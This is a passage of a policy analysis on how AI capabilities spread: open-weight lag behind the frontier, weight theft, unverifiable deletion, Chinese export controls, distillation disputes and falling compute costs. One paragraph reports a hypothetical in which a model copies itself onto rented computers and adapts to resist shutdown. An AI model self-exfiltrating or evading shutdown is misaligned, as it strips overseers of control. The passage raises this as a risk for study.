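Many users don't need their own hardware, because cloud companies run open-weight models and sell access. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would have cost $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cloud companies can still turn customers away, so people who want to hide what they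 are doing have a reason to get their own chips.

Serving a whole country takes far more hardware than running one copy. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, and each of these takes about two operations, so a token takes around 2 × 10¹¹ operations. If an AI agent produces 50 tokens a second and an H100 runs at a tenth of its top speed, one chip can support about ten agents. The three servers above might support a couple of hundred, but a million agents working around the clock would need about 100,000 chips, as many as it takes to train a frontier model. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of several, because agents also read a great deal of text and long documents take up memory.

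Control over chips can't stop people from having a copied model, but it limits how much they can do with it. That limit may hardly matter to someone planning a single cyberattack, who may need only one copy, but a government that wanted AI agents throughout its economy or army would need many chips. Barnett is especially concerned about models that can do AI research, because whoever holds one could use inference alone to find better training methods.

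### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Copying a model's weights takes only hours, so how quickly a capability spreads depends mostly on how soon someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. Researchers measure this delay by estimating how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open-weight models are now.

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes this comparison easier by putting models on a single scale. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analysis by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01, the index assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a number for how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. It gives each model the capability score that best predicts its results across all the benchmarks it has taken.

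Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the frontier had not been significantly better. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5 per cent of random resamples of the benchmark results. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag to six months.

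| Measurement | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average for January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average for January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| UK AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, open models from April and June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

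The general lag seems to have grown slightly, but the three-month figure is an average over nearly three years, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Kimi K3 fits the recent pattern. Epoch AI gives it a score of 157.3, between frontier models from early February and early March 2026, so it was about four and a half to five and a half months behind when Moonshot announced it.

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short cyber tasks, and it did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of a model four months older, but found its overall capabilities closer to those of GPT-5.2, which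 was six months older.

It is unclear whether the cyber lag is shrinking. UK AISI's two figures suggest that it is, but Epoch AI's later estimate, for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, is near the top of the institute's 2026 range. The difference may be due to different tests, or to two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that UK AISI has seen. The institute cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match those jumps. Kimi K3 apparently hadn't matched them by July, since *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models.

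In mid-2026, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance, compared with four to six months on public ones. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively for public tests. Some of the difference could also come from the testing, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up would lower the scores. But the longer lag is probably more accurate for ordinary work, since developers can't tune a model for unpublished tasks.

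### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these measurements count from a closed model's release, but the developer has had the model for some time by then. Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and the company announced it on 7 April. An open model that matched it four months after the announcement would be almost five and a half months behind. If a company never releases its best model, outsiders can't include it in the comparison, and open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

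The usual measure also gives only the age of the frontier model that today's open models match, and they may take more or less time to match today's frontier. In July, scaling01 extended the trend for Chinese models and projected that they would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score around March 2027, 11 months after that model was announced. That is roughly twice Kimi K3's lag, because Mythos Preview was a large jump. The projection assumes that the Chinese trend continues and relies on a score converted from Anthropic's own version of the index, so it could be off by several months in either direction.

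Open-weight developers have unreleased models too. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 eleven days before publishing the weights and must have been testing it before that. The lag between American and Chinese companies' best internal models may therefore be shorter or longer than the public lag. The public lag matters more to anyone worried about criminals, whereas a government worried about a rival state would want to know the internal lag.

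### Leaks and theft

A leak or theft can end the lag between open and closed models at once. When Llama 1 leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to websites hosting its files, but copies kept circulating. The damage was limited because Llama 1 was well behind the frontier. Its largest version scores about 110 on the Epoch AI index, while GPT-4, released a few weeks later, scores 126. That 16-point gap is twice the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Someone who stole a current frontier model's weights would have no such gap.

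RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known guide to preventing this, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. It defines five security levels according to the attackers that each should stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers making a modest effort.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: most operations by the states with the best hackers.
- Level 5: the operations those states care about most.

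RAND considered level 5 out of reach at the time and expected that reaching it would take years of work and help from governments. Its advice includes keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hardening the systems staff use to work with them.

Developers can also restrict how fast data leaves the building. At 10 megabits a second, Kimi K3's files would take two weeks to transfer, which gives a security team some time to notice. A thief could shorten this by compressing the files, and Barnett cites 2026 research on how aggressive compression makes weights easier to steal. Keeping few copies also conflicts with selling access, because every group of chips that serves customers needs the weights in its memory.

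A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may never find out, whereas nuclear inspectors can notice missing uranium. Stolen weights are also closer to a finished product than the centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan stole. The weights can run on a few servers with standard software, but Pakistan had to spend years building a plant before Khan's designs were useful.

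Barnett also suggests that a model might copy itself. A system that could rent computers, move its weights onto them and adapt when people tried to shut it down would be very hard to stop. He mentions a RAND report on emergency measures against such a system, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, but doubts that even these would be certain to work.

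### Why nobody can verify deletion

If two governments agreed that a model was too dangerous to keep, the company that owned it could delete every copy but couldn't prove it had. A company can prove that it has a file by showing it, but no comparable test shows that it hasn't kept a copy on another disk.

South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990 and then let international inspectors in. The inspectors compared production records from the country's enrichment plant with the remaining enriched uranium and found the amounts consistent. This worked because the plant could have produced only a limited amount of enriched uranium. Inspectors would have no such limit to check against for a model, because its weights can be copied any number of times.

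Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem, and ordinary training makes it worse. As Barnett explains, developers train a frontier model as many copies on different chips and save checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) along the way. Even a tamper-proof log of these files wouldn't prove that no copy remained, because someone could reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off, such as its power use. The developer has the easiest access to that hardware and may also have the strongest motive to keep a copy.

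He concludes that governments would have to monitor inference at any company that had trained such a model, and watch for weights leaving it. If only a small group had received the weights, governments might stop them from spreading further, but couldn't be sure they had. Preventing a dangerous training run, which needs thousands of chips, is much easier than finding every cluster that could run the trained model.

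### Open release is a choice

Although nobody can reverse a release, a developer can decide not to publish its next model. Meta published the weights of later Llama models but offered Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, only through paid access. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models and has withheld those of several of the strongest. OpenAI, which had kept GPT-3's weights private, published those of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025.

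A company that trails the frontier has less to lose by publishing its model's weights, and may gain users it couldn't have won by selling access. Open weights also let hospitals and banks run a model without sending their data to anyone, let researchers study how it works, and let people defending computer networks adapt it to their own systems. A blanket ban on publishing weights would remove these benefits, even for models too weak to do much harm.

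In August 2026, Zhipu decided to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu gave chosen security partners access first, then widened access, and finally published the weights. Two weeks is very little time for the rest of the world to patch its software. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

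Tse and colleagues propose suspending a release whenever a model crosses a "red line", for instance in its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They argue that the limit should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't monitor use afterwards. The framework is voluntary, and Zhipu would judge its own models. Still, a leading open-weight company has helped write down conditions under which it thinks developers should stop publishing.

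Such decisions matter a lot because few companies make them. Chinese developers have produced most of the best open-weight models since mid-2024, and the lag is almost the same if only their models are counted. One government, China's, therefore has authority over most of the companies that keep the lag short.

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft covers running restricted models abroad, but not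 foreigners' access to them over the internet. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, although the list isn't final.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Beijing gives up little with the exemption, since it couldn't recall the published models anyway. The licensing could matter more, because if a company needs even a simplified licence to publish a new model, officials can refuse it. Nothing in the draft suggests they plan to refuse licences regularly, and *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (Yicai Global, 2026) describes the revision as routine. But Beijing would have a legal means of ending the open release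 of its strongest models, at about the time Washington repealed its own controls on model weights.

How useful that power would be depends on the details. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) reports that models with 2 trillion or more parameters could face restrictions, which would cover Kimi K3. If the final list contains such a limit, a developer could train a model just below it, and the limit would probably go out of date as quickly as the American limits on computer exports did.

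If Chinese companies stopped publishing, everyone would keep the models they already had. The lag would then grow by about a month every month until another developer published a better model. Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored about eight points below Zhipu's GLM-5.1, which came out the same week. But Gemma 4 is a small model, and Google could publish a stronger one at any time. To end the release of open models near the frontier, all the developers at that level would have to agree to stop publishing, because any one of them could supply everyone else.

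## Training on the outputs of stronger models

Some of a model's abilities can spread even if its weights never leave the developer. Anyone with access to the model can save its answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Chips matter more if distillation explains only a little of China's catching up, but if it explains most of it, a developer can't sell a capability widely and keep it from competitors for long.

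### From probabilities to written answers

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then all at Google, named distillation in 2015. They wanted to transfer the abilities of a large neural network to a smaller one that was cheaper to run. Ordinary training uses only the right answer to each example. They also trained the small network (the student) on the probability that the large one (the teacher) gave to every possible answer.

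Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is". An ordinary training text contains only the word "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 7 per cent and "banana" almost nothing, so the student also gets information about which wrong answers are nearly right. The teacher computes a raw score *z*ᵢ for each possible answer *i* and converts the scores into probabilities:

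*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ ÷ *T*)

The sum runs over all possible answers. *T* is the temperature, and raising it evens out the probabilities so that the small ones have more influence on training. The student computes its own probabilities *q*ᵢ in the same way, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

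In one experiment, Hinton and his colleagues trained the student on images of handwritten digits with every 3 removed. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's outputs for other digits, which included small probabilities that those digits were 3s.

Customers of a closed model usually can't train a student model on the teacher's full probabilities, because developers don't release them. People therefore now also use "distillation" for the looser practice of training a student on text the teacher writes. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, prefers the term "synthetic data" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The developer collects questions and tasks, sends them to the teacher, discards bad answers and fine-tunes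 the student to predict the remaining ones, token by token. Answers that include the reasoning are the most useful, since the student can then imitate the steps as well as the result. Lambert thinks this is probably why Google stopped showing customers the full reasoning of its Gemini models.

A usable dataset doesn't need many answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

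### What a follower still has to build

The student has to be a fairly capable model already. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI estimates that these examples came to around 4 billion tokens. Most of the students belonged to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which Alibaba had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens, or 4,500 times as many.

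Fine-tuning on a teacher's text is also only an early stage of the later training. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems or programs that must pass a test, and training makes the methods that succeed more likely. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the big jumps in ability come from this stage. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so a teacher's answers can't replace them. Lambert adds that generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so the follower needs chips for it.

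A teacher can, however, greatly reduce the compute needed to start reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts. If it tries a problem 16 times, it has a 1.6 per cent chance of producing even one success to learn from. If imitating a teacher first raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81 per cent. Without the teacher, the model would need about 1,700 attempts at each problem to have the same chance.

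DeepSeek showed that a developer can train a model without using a stronger model's outputs. It trained one version of R1, called R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model with no fine-tuning on worked examples. This worked, though it was less efficient and the model sometimes mixed languages in its reasoning. Developers can also pay human experts to write out solutions, as American companies do at great expense. Millidge regards this as distillation from humans, and thinks Chinese companies could hire experts too but find it cheaper and less annoying to use a model. His own company, Zyphra, makes the same choice, so the practice is not limited to China.

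### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In a June letter to two senators, it said that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks through almost 25,000 accounts, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

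| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Skills it reportedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |

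The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collected these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, but cautions that they are one company's allegations and that nobody independent has checked the counts. Anthropic gives some specific evidence. It says that details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This pattern fits a company collecting training data, though an ordinary customer might switch quickly too.

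On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI added their own accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named the four companies in the table as well as StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

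Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and both American models were released after the middle of that year. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not for R1. The accusation may still be true, but the advisory is a poor guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

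The agencies also accused Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as a White House adviser had in July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. Two weeks is far too short to train a model of that size from scratch, but it could be enough for a late round of fine-tuning. Xian's reply also doesn't address the older Claude models that the agencies say Moonshot used. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concludes that Fable 5, as a source of training data, probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

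Most of the other public replies have come from the Chinese government. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the Commerce Ministry responded to the advisory by calling the accusations groundless and distillation a normal practice, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the accusations. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the Foreign Ministry also rejected the advisory but didn't address the allegations about individual companies. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, an annotated translation of an earlier Commerce Ministry statement, points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries do it all the time.

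The ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. In July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with taking data without permission. The main difference is that Moonshot publishes its weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Breaking those terms isn't obviously a crime. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, which may be why the American companies have lobbied instead of suing.

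### How much ability a student picks up

DeepSeek's experiment with R1 gives the clearest public results because it used the same teacher model to train student models of several sizes. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
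|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-weight student stayed within five points of R1 on MATH but fell more than twenty points behind on each of the other tests, so MATH alone overstates how much distillation transferred. The largest student also makes the method look slightly better than it is. It needs about a twentieth of the memory of R1, which has 671 billion weights in total, but it does almost as much computing for each token.

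Distillation helped small models more than reinforcement learning did. DeepSeek's paper on R1 also describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. It scored 47 per cent on AIME, about 26 points below the distilled model of the same size. But R1-Zero, which is as large as R1, reached 71 per cent without a teacher. Copying a large model is therefore the better way to get a good small one, but a company that can train a large model itself has much less need to copy another, at least for skills like mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

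Epoch AI estimated how much compute distillation saves by asking how much larger an ordinary training run would have to be to match a distilled model. Models distilled from R1 reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than an ordinary run would need, and their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Because distillation was only part of its recipe, Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that case. Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy and guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, but not tenfold.

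Some Chinese start-ups have roughly a tenth of the compute of the leading American developers. If distillation makes a follower's compute go three times as far, that tenfold disadvantage shrinks to about 3.3-fold, and if it makes it go six times as far, to about 1.7-fold. But the leaders also distil, often from their own unreleased models, so the gap narrows by less than these figures suggest.

### How much of the catching up it explains

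The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Scale and sophistication are evidence of effort, but a company can collect a great deal of data without getting much from it. An American official familiar with talks between the two governments told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

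At least one company collected enough data to matter. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, with MiniMax collecting most of them. The equivalent dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. But at the same length per exchange, they would amount to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, nearly as much as DeepSeek used to turn the Qwen models into decent reasoners. His conclusion is still plausible, because DeepSeek's own models could already reason well and had less to gain, but it doesn't follow from the small number of exchanges alone. The figures also cover only the Claude traffic that Anthropic detected.

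Lambert and Millidge both think that people overrate distillation, mainly because of the training that comes after it. Lambert describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the first step in a long process that also includes more data, filtering and extensive reinforcement learning. As developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, the early imitation contributes less to the final result. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Developers of open reasoning models have struggled to improve their students by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller, unexpected model works best. Millidge says that Chinese progress would not suffer massively if access to American models stopped.

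The timing of China's progress gives them some support. SCSP's approximate readings of the Epoch Capabilities Index show the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinking from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 points in January 2025, then growing to about 9 points by November 2025. China therefore did most of its catching up before or around the start of the campaigns the agencies describe, and it lost ground during their first year. Chinese developers may have distilled American models earlier, and without distillation the gap might have grown further in 2025. SCSP says that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

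Lambert's account seems more convincing for established skills such as mathematics, where a follower can learn from many models and check answers automatically, than for new ones. Lambert agrees that distillation is very useful for extending a model to a field where American companies are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Distillation may therefore do less to raise a follower's general level than to shorten the time that a company is alone in having a capability after it starts selling it.

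### What would settle the disagreement

The most direct test would be to take two copies of the same large base model, train only one on a stronger model's answers, then give both the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning and compare them on unpublished tests. A large difference that persisted through reinforcement learning would support the agencies, while one that mostly disappeared would support Lambert and Millidge. Chinese developers may have run comparisons like this internally, but they have little reason to publish the results now.

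American companies have also begun making distillation harder, which creates a rough natural experiment. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had reduced the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. If Chinese models depend heavily on that reasoning, they should start to fall behind over the following months.

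Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but it is late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites one anonymous person who said that better safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also reports delays at DeepSeek. Zhipu did release GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches models three or four times its size. The evidence that safeguards caused these delays is thin so far, and large training runs often finish late for ordinary reasons.

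The November rule on renting American chips abroad will make later delays harder to interpret. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, whether or not it can still distil stronger models. But a chip shortage would slow a company's progress in everything, whereas losing access to stronger models for distillation should do most damage in new fields where only closed American models perform well. Timing may also help distinguish the two causes, because data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until about mid-February to obtain licences. If Chinese models fall behind before then, and mainly in those fields, distillation probably mattered a good deal.

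### Selling access and keeping a lead

Through distillation, a customer who can only ask a model questions can collect enough answers to train part of its ability into a different model. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that export controls on chips don't cover unauthorised distillation. Anthropic points out that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, and therefore sees it as a reason to keep the controls. It also warns that a distilled model probably won't inherit the original's safeguards, so a dangerous skill could spread without them.

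A mechanic with a smuggled spinning jenny could take it apart and build one that worked as well, and Soviet engineers had IBM machines to study when they designed compatible computers. But someone who distils a closed model can study only its outputs, and the seller can cut off access to them at any time.

A developer would lose very little revenue by cutting off only the distillers. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, the 4 billion tokens in DeepSeek's R1 dataset would sell for $200,000. Even 400 billion would bring in only $20 million, about a thousandth of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. Telling distillers from other customers is the larger expense. Anthropic acknowledged that its October safeguards lost it some revenue, took a lot of engineering work, and could disrupt legitimate users. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected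 distillers, so a wrongly suspected customer would be paying for worse answers without knowing it.

A developer could avoid the problem of identifying outside customers by keeping its best model for its own researchers, or by offering it only to a few customers it trusts. It would then lose most of the income from the model that is most expensive to build, at a time when the leading companies have enormous compute bills. A less drastic option is to offer the model only inside the developer's own products, where the developer controls more of what users see. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling direct access for other firms to build on, because it is a basic part of the business.

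Competition makes withholding a capability even harder. If one company stops selling it while another offers something similar, followers can use the other company's model, and the first company loses revenue for little benefit. For this reason, Anthropic has asked other American developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences. The game between two developers involves the same difficulty, but here the developers share an interest in protecting their products from cheaper competitors.

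Even if all the closed companies cooperated, they could protect only what their models do better than the best open-weight ones. Anyone can distil an open model without an account, using its full output probabilities, as Hinton and his colleagues did with their own models. Once an open developer reaches a new level of capability, the closed companies can no longer withhold that level from other followers, so refusing customers can protect a lead of only months.

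## The falling compute cost of a given capability

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year, even for a developer that never copies anyone's model, because researchers keep finding better designs, training methods and data. This matters for containment because chips are the input that governments can control best. If a dangerous capability takes ten thousand chips today and a hundred in three years, chip controls that now stop most people may by then stop hardly anyone.

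### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare two training methods by how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 8 × 10²⁴ operations and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁴, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. The gain can depend on the size of the training run, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function *f*(*C*). A run of *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) operations with the new method matches the performance of a run of *C* operations with the old one.

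Forecasters usually simplify this to a single yearly gain, *g*. A capability that first took *C* operations takes *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. It comes within a budget of *B* operations when *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ equals *B*, which gives

*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln(*g*)

At $2 per chip-hour and 30 per cent utilisation, cutting a training run's compute to a thousandth of the original would reduce its cost from $190 million to $190,000.

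| Yearly gain *g* | Time for the compute needed to halve | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| 16 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 1.7 years |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the fall, so a millionfold fall takes only twice as long as a thousandfold one. The wait depends far more on *g*, and published estimates of *g* run from about 3 to 60. Chips also improve, so a dollar buys more computing power each year, about 1.3 times as much by the figure Barnett uses in the study of 36 training advances. If *g* is 3, the dollar cost falls 3.9-fold a year, and a thousandfold fall in cost takes 5.1 years instead of 6.3.

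### Why estimates of the yearly gain differ

The estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to a roughly twofold to sixfold fall each year, a range the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the data end before reasoning models appeared.

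The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, gives much higher estimates of the yearly fall in training compute. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. At each score level, he picked out every model that had reached it with less training compute than any before, and drew a line through them. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall at that level. The median across levels was 16-fold, and a mean using weights Scher chose by judgement was about 60-fold. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

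The median and the mean are far apart because the individual lines vary so much. One shows a twofold fall a year, and another shows a 30,000-fold fall, which Epoch AI treats as an obvious outlier. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band and probably used far less. The gap arose because xAI had used compute wastefully or on abilities the index didn't measure, not because AI training had been transformed in a week. But the line stays very steep without Grok 3, so that model alone doesn't explain the result.

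Comparing models from the same company avoids some of this noise. Alibaba released two Qwen models seven and a half months apart, and the later one beat the earlier one with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 40-fold a year.

Critics make two main objections to such high figures. Developers increasingly train with particular benchmarks in mind, so a newer model can match an older one's scores without being as useful. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to inference. The smaller Qwen model cost more to run than the larger one because it wrote much more. Scher replies that inference is usually cheap compared with what a malicious user could pay, and points to a study in which a working cyberattack cost about $24. That seems right for a single attack,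 but less so for a government or company that wants to run a model all day. One critic who called the method unreliable still forecast a 13-fold fall over a year for one model, compared with Scher's forecast of 20-fold, so they disagreed more about how well the rate had been measured than about the rate itself.

Ho and colleagues' lower estimate has problems too. Their statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, some of the apparent progress over time is really a difference between companies. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate. In its commentary, Epoch AI calls this objection potentially devastating.

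Epoch AI has collected these and other estimates, including a later one by Ho and colleagues (2025) and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

| Estimate | Coverage | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3 | 1.5 to 64, recalculated with newer data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3 | 2 to 40 |
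| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted mean) | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher wanted to know how quickly followers can reproduce an existing capability, and followers can use synthetic data and distillation from models that already have it. The usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into those stronger models. The rate at which the frontier would advance with a fixed number of chips is a different measure, and probably lower, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

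### Gains that appear only at large scale

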